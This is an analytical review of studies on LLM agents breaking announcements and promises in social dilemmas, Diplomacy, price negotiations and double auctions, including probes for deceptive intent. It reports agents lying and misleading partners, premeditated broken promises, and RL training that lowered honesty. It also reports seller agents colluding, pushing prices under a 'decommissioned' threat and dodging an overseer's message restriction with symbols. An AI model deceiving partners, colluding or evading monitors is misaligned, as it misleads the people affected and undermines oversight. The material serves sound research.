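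In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, about 98% of the Llama agents said they would volunteer, but the payoffs show that nobody did in any of the 20 groups. Promises can backfire in this game because an agent that believes someone else will volunteer earns more by staying out. Each of the five agents in a group lost 5 points, for a group total of −25. A single volunteer would have raised the total to 4.

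Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 broke more announcements in this game because it learned to free-ride on the other volunteers. If so, free-riding did not help GPT-5.2 overall, since all five agents were copies of it and their average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the tenth.

### Breaking one's word and still cooperating

GPT-5.2 and Llama broke almost the same share of announcements in the diner's dilemma, yet one always defected and the other almost always cooperated. The payoffs reveal what they ordered. If k of the five agents order the cheap dish, the average payoff is

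2 + k/5,

so it is 2 when everyone orders the expensive dish and 3 when everyone orders the cheap one.

| Model | Usual announcement | Usual order | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first round | Cheap | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, later rounds | Expensive | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Expensive | Cheap | 2.99 |

GPT-5.2 promised to keep the bill low and then ran it up, a switch that its private plans had usually stated already. Llama announced that it would run up the bill and then kept it low. Its announcements were false, but it cooperated, because cooperation depends on what an agent orders and not on what it says. (The thesis by Shi says that Llama announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but five agents doing that would have earned 2.00.)

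It is unclear why Llama did this. An agent that switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains 5 points of enjoyment and pays 1.20 more towards the bill, so each agent earned 3.80 fewer points a round by ordering the cheap dish, whatever the others did. Llama's agents didn't trust each other to cooperate either, with an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5.

The same habit did not help the Llama groups in the El Farol bar game. Nearly every agent announced that it would go, then stayed home. The payoffs imply that only one agent visited the bar in 1,000 decisions, and it earned 10 points. The agents did the opposite of what they said so consistently that their announcements predicted their actions almost perfectly, and an agent that noticed this could have gone to an empty bar.

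In the diner's dilemma, Claude's agents suddenly became more honest in their announcements, but they ordered the expensive dish in nearly every round both before and after the change. Their earnings therefore stayed at about 2.00, while their trust in each other rose from 1.00 to 2.92 over the ten rounds.

In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both ended up keeping more than 90% of their announcements, but only Claude became more generous. The average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so the payoffs imply the following contributions, out of 5 tokens:

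| Model | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.0 | 0.4 |

As the game was repeated, GPT-5.2 began to announce truthfully that it would give nothing. Claude's agents at first promised tokens and gave none, but by the end they made smaller sacrifices than full cooperation requires and mostly kept their word about them. Claude did best in the weakest-link game, where all five agents announced the maximum effort and delivered it in every round of every trial. In that game, as in the stag hunt, an agent has no reason to break such a promise if it expects the others to keep theirs.

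Messages can also become less truthful over time. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation with free conversation and no formal announcements. The share of fabricated messages rose two- to sevenfold between the early and late rounds as the agents' settlement deteriorated. Agents with the same goal deceived each other in 29% of their messages, compared with 22% for agents with competing goals. The gap was much larger when measured per opportunity to deceive, because the competitors talked less and hoarded resources. These rates count false statements of any kind, so they aren't comparable with rates of broken announcements.

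### Mixed groups

Llama does much worse in the diner's dilemma when the other diners are not copies of itself. In some trials, Shi and colleagues placed a single agent among four copies of another model and had that agent announce first or last. Each cell gives the single agent's average payoff, followed by that of the other four.

| Single agent | Other four | Single agent speaks first | Single agent speaks last |
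|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82, 2.37 | 0.23, 2.68 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02, 2.62 | −0.10, 2.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15, 2.60 | 6.31, 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99, 1.95 | 5.54, 1.98 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.01, 2.00 |

The gaps between Llama and the other two models appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. They are large because every expensive dish adds 1.20 points to each diner's share of the bill. An agent that orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one gets −1.80 points, and the others get 3.20 each.

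Shi and colleagues think the gaps arise because Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts its own choice to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. When the others announce that they will order the cheap dish, Llama therefore orders it, but the others then order the expensive one.

This explanation could fit the groups with four GPT-5.2 agents, which broke 79–88% of their announcements, but it fits the groups with four Claude agents much less well. When Llama spoke first, the Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements. The payoffs imply that they almost always ordered the expensive dish, so they must have announced it about 86% of the time. Llama still ordered the cheap dish in about half of the rounds, so most of its losses came after the others had told it the truth.

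Llama's behaviour among its own copies supports the same conclusion, because those agents ordered the cheap dish after everyone had announced the expensive one. Shi and colleagues also measured how often an agent's action matched another agent's announcement. Claude's choices matched Llama's announcements 71–80% of the time, while Llama's matched Claude's 54–55% of the time. By that measure, Claude followed Llama more than the reverse. But a match can be a coincidence, since an agent that always orders the expensive dish will match anyone who announces it.

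A simpler explanation is that Llama is more likely to order the cheap dish whatever the others say. It adapted somewhat, though. The payoffs imply that it ordered that dish in 31–58% of rounds as the single agent, compared with 99% among its own copies.

Speaking last did not protect Llama, whose average payoff fell from 0.82 to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and from 0.02 to −0.10 among Claude agents. Shi and colleagues argue that a trusting agent loses more when it has more announcements to go on, but every agent reads all the announcements before it acts. Speaking last only gives an agent more information before its own announcement. Speaking order mattered more for GPT-5.2, which chose the cheap dish in about two thirds of rounds when it spoke first among Llama agents and almost never when it spoke last.

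The published results are harder to trust for trials that used two agents of one model and three of another. In the diner's dilemma, they show two Llama agents earning 2.85 points more than their three GPT-5.2 partners. The other results for that pair show the reverse, which suggests that someone swapped the labels.

A payoff gap doesn't always mean that one model exploited another. In Shi and colleagues' full results for the El Farol bar game, a single Claude agent that spoke last among four Llama agents earned 8.55 points a round, while the Llama agents earned 0.04. The Llama agents had announced that they would go to the bar but then stayed at home, leaving it empty for Claude. Claude took nothing from them, because an agent that stays at home earns 0 whatever the others do. This gap is larger than the maximum of 5.00 points given in the conference abstract, and the paper describes the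 gaps in this game as minimal.

The other agents in a group can also change how often a model keeps its announcements. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements when it played with copies of itself, but only 21–27% as the single agent among four Claude agents. Claude broke 27% with copies of itself and 44–58% as the single agent among GPT-5.2 agents. In both cases the single agent's rate moved towards the majority's, but nobody's payoff changed because both models kept ordering the expensive dish.

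Trust ratings are a poor warning of losses in these groups. Llama's trust in the Claude agents rose from about 2.0 in the first five rounds to 3.3 in the last five, while Llama earned about 0 points a round. The rise fits the rating scale, because the top rating is for agents that reliably follow through on what they say, and the Claude agents mostly did. Shi's thesis instead presents the rise as a failure of trust to track exploitation.

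### Declaring attacks in a sustainability game

The announcements in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* are threats and offers of peace. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents, each connected to about five neighbours, build up industry and military forces for up to 40 turns. An agent can attack one neighbour per turn. If it has the larger force, it wins and takes some of the neighbour's industry. An agent that loses all its industry is out of the game. Polluting industry and excess military force use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out.

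The researchers also told the agents, falsely, that green energy could restore the biosphere. The program blocked restoration, so green energy could only slow the decline. The researchers call this gaslighting and compare it to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates the environmental benefits of what it does. Every condition included the false claim, so the experiment can't show how the agents would have behaved if they had known the truth.

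In most conditions, an agent could declare whom it would attack on the next turn, or that it would attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did.

| Category | Declaration | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest peace | No attack | No attack |
| Honest threat | Attack on a named neighbour | Attack on that neighbour |
| Bluff | Attack on a named neighbour | No attack |
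| Diversion | Attack on a named neighbour | Attack on a different one |
| Backstab | No attack | Attack |

When the prompt did not mention lying, 44% of declarations were false, compared with 65% when it said that agents were allowed to lie. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs stayed between 0.4% and 2%.

Of these, only a backstab breaks a promise to cooperate. A bluff leaves the neighbour better off than the declaration suggested, much like Llama's announcements of the expensive dish. The low rate of backstabs doesn't show that agents usually kept promises of peace. The rate is a share of all declarations, so it could be low because agents rarely declared peace.

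Some declarations may also have been false because the agent changed its plan. The agents made them a turn in advance, and an agent that sees its target build a larger force has a good reason to call off the attack or choose someone weaker. The program would record this as a bluff or a diversion even if the declaration was sincere.

Some agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been in earlier turns. This information made backstabs rarer but left the overall rate of false declarations about the same. It also helped more agents survive, as did being allowed to lie. The table gives the averages for the main runs, in which agents could always see their neighbours' resources.

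| Condition | Biosphere left at the end | Agents that survived |
|---|---|---|
| No declarations | 26% | 65% |
| Declarations | 40% | 26% |
| Declarations and permission to lie | 46% | 40% |
| Declarations and honesty records | 54% | 32% |
| Declarations, permission and records | 61% | 47% |

Declarations made the biosphere less likely to run out but made any given agent more likely to be eliminated. The biosphere ran out in 40% of runs without declarations and in 7% of runs with them. The 7% figure exaggerates the effect of declarations alone, because half of those runs also had honesty records, and the biosphere never ran out in that half. In runs with declarations but no records, it ran out 13% of the time. The published percentages suggest there were about 60 runs with declarations but only about 15 without them, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

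The average number of attacks per run rose from 303 to 334, so the agents didn't become more peaceful. The researchers conclude that declarations concentrated the attacks, eliminating many agents while leaving a core of survivors with a healthier biosphere. The biosphere may also have lasted longer partly because fewer agents were left to expand their industry and armies.

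## Are broken announcements planned?

An agent that breaks an announcement may have meant to from the start, changed its mind, or picked its action without considering the announcement. The action alone doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have looked at the reasons agents write when they act, the plans they write beforehand, and the numbers inside the model as it chooses.

### What agents write when they break an announcement

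In the one-shot games of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, each model gave a brief reason for its action. Shi and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.1, assess all 20,428 reasons that accompanied broken announcements. It read each reason with the announcement and the action, and scored the case for awareness of deception.

| Score | What the reason contains | Share of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
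| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 50% |
| 2 | The announcement as a fact, but not the departure from it | 4% |
| 3 | The departure in neutral words, such as "reconsidering" | 30% |
| 4 | Words such as "lie", "break promise" or "betray" | 5% |
| 5 | Game theory, the privacy of the choice, or the chance that others will deviate | 12% |

For example, GPT-5-nano announced a catch of 1 fish and then took 5. It wrote that the lake could sustain that catch and never mentioned the announcement, so its explanation scored 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced 0 and also took 5, but it wrote that nothing in the rules enforced announcements, so its explanation scored 4.

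The models differ widely. The next table groups the published counts by model.

| Model | Departure not acknowledged (1–2) | Neutral words (3) | Explicit or strategic (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 28% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 41% | 11% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 46% | 12% |
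| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% | 39% | 40% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models usually break announcements without expressing any awareness of it. Their counts support this for all nine models if only scores of 4 and 5 count as awareness. But the scale describes the middle score, 3, as implicit awareness, and if that counts too, only four of the nine models usually failed to acknowledge the departure. The overall share without acknowledgement is 54%, or 42% if GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are excluded.

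Silence about an announcement is also weak evidence that the model overlooked it. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, and another line in it asked for the action only. Since announcements don't affect the payoffs, a model can briefly explain the best action without mentioning them. OpenAI also filters the reasoning its models reveal, so the judge may not have seen all the reasoning from the two models with the highest rates of silence. Because the judge scored only broken announcements, nobody knows how often the models mention an announcement when they keep it.

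A written reason can even describe an intention the model never had. In one fishing case that scored 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained that it had "announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", but the researchers had assigned that announcement, so Claude made up the motive afterwards. The judge also gave a 5 to the case in which Claude caught nothing because it didn't trust the others' total, though that reason includes no plan to deceive them.

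Similar problems affect written reasoning outside games. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models based an answer on a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint, and others in which a model kept reasoning long after it had settled on its answer. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) likewise found that written reasoning doesn't always indicate the final decision. Still, the length of the reasoning was related to deception in the games of *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), where models write their own messages. Reasoning models wrote significantly more before acting when their action contradicted their message. The extra length could reflect planning or just a harder decision.

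### What agents plan beforehand

A plan written before the announcement can't be an excuse made up afterwards. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie*, each agent privately recorded an intended action, then announced one, then chose. Shi and colleagues define the premeditation rate as

(broken announcements where the plan differed from the announcement and the action followed the plan) / (all broken announcements).

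If Ann privately plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then orders as planned, her broken announcement counts as premeditated. If she plans and announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, the broken announcement counts as impulsive.

The formula printed in the paper leaves out the condition that the action follow the plan. This makes no difference in games with two options, but in the other three games an agent could plan to give 0 tokens, announce 5 and then give 2. The formula would count that as premeditated, although the agent did not follow its plan.

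The table gives the rates for groups of identical models, calculated from the published breakdown.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Over 99% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Public goods game | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Weakest link | 76% | None broken | 75% |
| Common resource | 54% | 89% | 28% |
| El Farol bar | 32% | 74% | 100% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4.5% | 44% | 87% |

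Across all groups, 79% of broken announcements were premeditated. The rate was above 90% where agents broke the most announcements, namely GPT-5.2 and Llama in the diner's dilemma and Llama in the El Farol bar game. At the other extreme, GPT-5.2 broke 292 of its 1,000 announcements in the volunteer's dilemma but had planned only 13 of those breaks.

The structure of the games explains part of this range. In the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, no message an agent receives after planning should change its choice, but in the volunteer's dilemma, an agent that has offered to volunteer has good reason to drop out if another agent also offers. GPT-5.2 also often dropped its plan to follow its announcement. The two differed 197 times in the volunteer's dilemma, and in 184 of those cases it did what it had announced.

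An agent's premeditation rate also depends on which models it plays with. In the diner's dilemma, Llama's rate was over 99% when it played with its own copies but 60–67% when it was the only Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents. In about a third of its broken announcements in the mixed group, Llama had planned to do what it announced and then did something else.

The rate can be wrong when an agent's plan depends on what others say. The planning prompt includes a question about how the agent will react to the other announcements, but the comparison uses only the agent's single intended action. An agent that plans to volunteer unless somebody else offers would count as impulsive if it dropped out after another offer, even though it followed its plan.

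The measure can also count a lie as premeditated when the agent planned only the action. For example, Ann might plan to order the expensive dish and to say so, but then announce the cheap one after hearing three others announce it. If she still orders the expensive dish, her false announcement counts as premeditated, although she hadn't planned to make it. A planned break also doesn't have to be selfish. Llama's agents in the diner's dilemma planned to announce the expensive dish and order the cheap one.

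With those limits, the plans predict behaviour well. Across all groups, agents broke 90% of the announcements that differed from their plans and 17% of those that matched. The program showed each agent its plan again before the agent announced and before it acted, so part of this difference could come from agents following their own text. Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation and caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

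### Can a break be both planned and unmentioned?

The explanations in the one-shot games suggest that models often break announcements without noticing, while the private plans in the repeated games suggest that they usually break them on purpose. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. In the one-shot games, a model first saw its announcement in the prompt that asked for its action, so it could not plan a false one.

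In the repeated games, the planning prompt had separate questions about what action the agent would take and what it would say in public. It also instructed the agent to maximise its outcome and described the last step as its "actual choice". Separating the questions may suggest to an agent that the answers should differ. Shi and colleagues did not run the games without the planning step, so nobody knows how many of the planned breaks the prompt caused.

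The prompt can't account for every broken announcement. Claude answered the same questions 1,000 times in the weakest-link game, and its announcement matched its plan every time. In the fishing game, Llama's announcements differed from its plans in only about 3% of cases. The questions may lead an agent to announce one thing and plan another, but whether it does depends on the model and on what it stands to gain.

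The two measures also record different things. An agent can plan one action and announce another without ever writing that it is misleading anyone. If it planned to order the expensive dish because that pays more, announced the cheap one, and later justified its order by the payoffs alone, the break would be premeditated but would score 1 for awareness.

### What happens inside the model

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tried to detect an agent's intent without relying on anything it wrote about that intent. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The researchers saved Gemma-3-12B's activations at layer 32 of 48, at the token where the agent stated its action. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations which of two groups a case belongs to.

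In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the program flipped some actions at random, so defections that agents chose can be compared with defections caused by a flip. The probe covered 1,261 rounds in which an agent with the deceptive persona promised cooperation and the program recorded a defection. The agent had chosen to defect in 1,236 of them. In the other 25, it had chosen to cooperate and the program had flipped its action.

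The researchers scored the probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen intended defection than to a randomly chosen accidental one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The data contain 25 × 1,236, or 30,900, such pairs.

| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 1.00 |
| Facts from the prompt, such as past actions and the round number | 0.76 |
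| Words of the public message | 0.65 |
| Words of the private reasoning | 0.50 |

The researchers tested the probe on games that were not in its training data. When they shuffled the labels, its AUC fell to 0.39, so its performance with the real labels did not come from a leak between the training and test games.

Even so, the perfect score is much less informative than it looks. The probe read the activations as the agent was stating "Cooperate" or "Defect", and the two groups differ in exactly that choice. Any model must represent the word it is about to write, so the probe detected a decision to defect. That is not the same as an intention to break a promise, since the agent wrote its message after choosing and had not yet promised anything.

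A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a detector works when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The Gemma experiment can't test rates that low because it had only 25 accidental defections, so a single false alarm is a rate of 4%.

The result for private reasoning is uncertain for the same reason. Tirapongprasert and colleagues take it as confirmation that the reasoning did not reveal the intention to lie, but their classifier only counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it could miss an argument that a reader would follow easily. The 95% confidence interval, 0.36 to 0.65, also does not rule out a modest signal.

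The deceptive agents also had a persona that invited deception, and detectors that recognise instructed deception often fail on spontaneous deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested such detectors on two Llama models. Their AUC for separating deception from truthful answers was 0.90 to 1.00 when the deception was instructed, but 0.53 to 0.72 when it was spontaneous.

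A probe may detect the model's instructions rather than the lie. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applied probes to the activations over inserted replies that made no claim. The probes still identified which instructions the model had received. The Gemma comparison avoids this error because all 1,261 cases share one persona, but it can't show that the probe would work on an agent without that persona.

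It is also unclear whether the persona's false promises were part of a strategy. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that many test cases for deception detectors may not involve strategic deception, in which a model deliberately tries to mislead someone. The deceptive Gemma agents promised to cooperate in most rounds, whether they defected or cooperated, so the promise may have been more a part of the character than a means to a particular defection.

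Shi and colleagues suggest using probes alongside their measures of behaviour. To detect an intention to break a promise, researchers would have to record an agent's activations while it writes its announcement without a deceptive persona, then compare the activations for announcements it later keeps with those for announcements it breaks. The agent would also have to announce before it acts, as in the repeated games, because otherwise the prompt for the message would include the chosen action and a probe could detect that instead of an intention.

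## What do messages and promises do in negotiation and market games?

In a simple dilemma, an agent announces one of a few actions, so researchers can compare the announcement directly with what the agent does next, as Shi and colleagues did in their repeated games. Negotiation is harder to score because talking is part of playing the game. Promises are often partial ("I'll stay off your border this year") or conditional ("I'll back your attack if you pull your fleet out"), and agents can mislead each other about facts, such as what an item cost, as well as about their intentions.

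### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins. Every turn, the players negotiate and then submit their orders simultaneously. Nothing they say is binding. One unit can support another's attack, so players need allies among their rivals. The version with free messaging is called full-press Diplomacy.

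Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model trained on human games with a planning algorithm. A later analysis credited its success mainly to its strategy, not its communication. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play without special training. They then tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games:

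1. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defence (not attacking), neutrality (not interfering), offence (attacking together) and support (helping another player's unit). If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about.
2. A second copy checked the promise against France's next orders. It counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

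The table shows the share of promises broken. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are calculated from the published rates for each type.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% | About 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% | About 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% | 51% |

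All four models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than promises to leave someone alone. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit their freedom most. But a player that forgot all its promises could produce the same pattern, because a promise of support requires one particular order, while almost any order is compatible with a promise not to attack Germany, for example. Lack of skill may also contribute, because the game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders in the benchmark games, and support orders were often invalid.

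The mix of promises explains only part of the difference in how often the models broke them. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were for joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2, it would still have broken only about 40% of them. The rest of the gap comes mostly from defence and neutrality promises, which Kimi-K2 broke nearly three times as often as Gemini did.

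These rates are rough because each model played eight games, and the judging adds more uncertainty. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three settings, its verdicts agreed 84% of the time, but the reported kappa of 0.5 (a measure that corrects for chance) implies that chance alone would produce 68% agreement. GPT-4o could also make the same mistakes at all three settings. The published procedure has no separate category for a conditional promise that lapsed because the other player didn't do their part.

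Talk might restrain a strong player. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scoring scale when players could not send messages, but by only 0.65 points when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. They did not test whether the two gaps differed significantly, and they tracked other models' promises but not o3's.

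### How models and people negotiate in Diplomacy

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares the style of models' and human players' messages using eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. In human games, players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year, though the strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was only 0.24. Players who wrote more also used more of every tactic, so the correlations may partly reflect how much they wrote.

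Three models then replied to the last message in each of 1,000 negotiation phases from human games. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A small Llama model trained on the output of a reasoning model was furthest from it, with its largest gaps in discussing moves and sharing information. All three shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance less often than people did. Training the models on 18,420 turns from successful human phases brought them closer to people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies.

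None of the eight tactics is a promise or a lie, so the comparison doesn't show whether models are less reliable than people. A model that learns to apologise like a human player might still break the same promises again. Li and colleagues did not test whether the trained models won more games.

### Misleading the other side about a price

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude agents in Anthropic's Project Deal traded real goods on behalf of about seventy people, closing 186 deals worth more than $4,000. An agent in such a market has to know its client's price limit, but the other side could use that number against the client if the agent revealed it.

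*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies how honestly agents describe their limits and how readily they believe each other. A buyer and a seller have up to six rounds to agree on a price for an everyday item such as a bag of rice. In each round, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they continue, and both get nothing if they never agree.

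Suppose the buyer would pay up to $2.60 for the rice and the seller would accept $1.60. Any price in between leaves both better off and splits the same $1 gain between them, with a higher price giving more of it to the seller. The researchers varied whether both agents, one agent or neither knew the other's limit. An uninformed agent knew only the range the other's limit came from.

Five models each played both roles, with 80 trials per condition. GPT-5.2 scored the informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest), and the uninformed agent's credulity from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting). The table shows scores, averaged over the two roles, for the conditions where only one side was informed.

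| Model | Honesty of informed side | Credulity of uninformed side | Uninformed buyer's share of the gain | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 58% | 64% |

A score of 1 means "misleading but technically true". In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. Outright lies were rarer, though a Claude Opus 4.7 seller once claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one. The study reports average scores, not the share of agents that misled their partner. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order but distinguished lying from misleading differently.

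A credulity score of 2 means the agent evaluates claims critically, so the uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. By Farrell and Rabin's test, these agents had no reason to believe a seller's claim about its costs, because every seller wants the buyer to think its costs are high. When neither side knew the other's limit, most credulity scores fell below 2.

Yet the misled, uninformed side took 58–70% of the gain, although standard theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the opening offers. In about two thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with a price beyond the other side's real limit, which agents that knew the limit rarely did. For example, a buyer that doesn't know the seller needs at least $1.60 may open at $1.25, which works like a commitment to a tough position. The informed agents made softer opening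 offers and conceded more.

To measure the effect of messages, the researchers removed them from GPT-5.2's games and left only the prices. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's barely changed. So the messages had helped the uninformed buyer, even though the seller was trying to mislead it. The test removed both sides' messages at once, so it can't show whose messages made the difference.

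Lying may help slightly when different models negotiate with each other. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated business-school cases, and a judge model found lie rates from about 11% for Grok-4 to 40% for Gemini-3-Pro. A side with a 100% lie rate would get an estimated 3.2 percentage points more of the gain against a side with a lie rate of zero. This is a correlation, so other traits of the models that lie could account for it. Lie rates were often higher when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 23% in deals with several issues to 50% in price-only deals, where claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

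### What training for profit changes

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its share of the gain. When they trained one role against an untrained partner, the price moved in the trained side's favour by 35–47% of the available gain. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. One version of the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

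Training both sides did not cancel these effects out. The price moved in the seller's favour. Each side had also learned to demand more, so the agents closed fewer deals. Because both sides got nothing when a deal failed, this reduced their combined gain by up to 14% of the maximum.

Without messages, the trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage. The trained seller kept its high prices, but its deal rate dropped from 63% to 2.5% when it was the uninformed side. The researchers conclude that the seller relies on aggressive offers, but the drop suggests it still needed messages to get them accepted.

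Training may also lower the honesty score without changing the messages much. In one published example, the messages before and after joint training were nearly identical pleasantries, and only the prices had become more extreme. The result also comes from one small model with its written reasoning switched off.

### When accurate information causes deals to fail

If false claims distort bargaining, agents that know the truth might be expected to do better. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models by revealing the other side's real values directly, which is what perfectly honest messages would do. In one experiment, a buyer and a seller took turns making offers, and the last message could only accept or reject. The researchers scored each result as

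4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value, c the seller's cost and p the price. An even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. With six messages, GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when agents learned the exact values and not merely whether a deal was possible. Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17, the score that would result if one side took about 96% of the gain every time.

In a second experiment, three buyers and three sellers each named one price without talking. Knowing exact values instead of only how the buyers and sellers ranked reduced the total gain from 95% to 64% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. Suppose an item is worth $90 to a buyer and costs a seller $40. If the buyer bids $50 because it knows the cost, and the seller asks $80 because it knows the value, they don't trade and lose a joint gain of $50. Honesty about private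 values can therefore make a market work worse when agents use the information to hold out for better prices.

### Sellers who can message one another

In the earlier sections' games, cooperation mostly helped everyone it affected, but sellers who cooperate to keep prices high do so at the buyers' expense. For the sellers, a high price resembles a public good, because all of them benefit if it holds and each is tempted to undercut the others. A higher cooperation rate in a market game may mean only that sellers are colluding more successfully.

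In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five buyers and five sellers, all running on GPT-4.1, trade metal for 30 rounds. Each lot of metal cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price halfway between them. In one condition, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

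When sellers could send messages, their private reasoning showed more coordination, they asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more similar over time. The table gives averages over ten sessions per condition. The last two rows are rough calculations from the published prices and profits.

| | With seller messages | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
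| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |
| 95% confidence interval for profit | $381–521 | $385–919 |
| Lots sold, out of a possible 150 | About 43 | About 79 |
| Buyers' total gain | About $410 | About $980 |

Every lot sold creates a gain of $20, whatever the price. The seller gets $10.52 of that at a price of $90.52, compared with $7.71 at the lower price. Sellers who could talk seem to have earned more per lot but sold only about half as many. If so, buyers' total gain fell by more than half, and sellers earned less overall too.

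The profit intervals overlap widely, so the fall in profit could be due to chance. The price is only just above $90, which the researchers treat as the competitive level. That benchmark is a convention, because with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, everyone could trade at any price between $80 and $100.

Pressure from management affected prices more than messages did. When sellers who could talk also read a warning from their chief executive that they would be "decommissioned" without healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26, but their total profit was only $378. According to the warning, management scored sellers on the price of completed trades, which gave them a reason to prefer a few expensive sales. An overseer that read the messages and could restrict them lowered the price to $86.24. Some sellers responded to the restriction by sending single symbols, such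 as a downward arrow.

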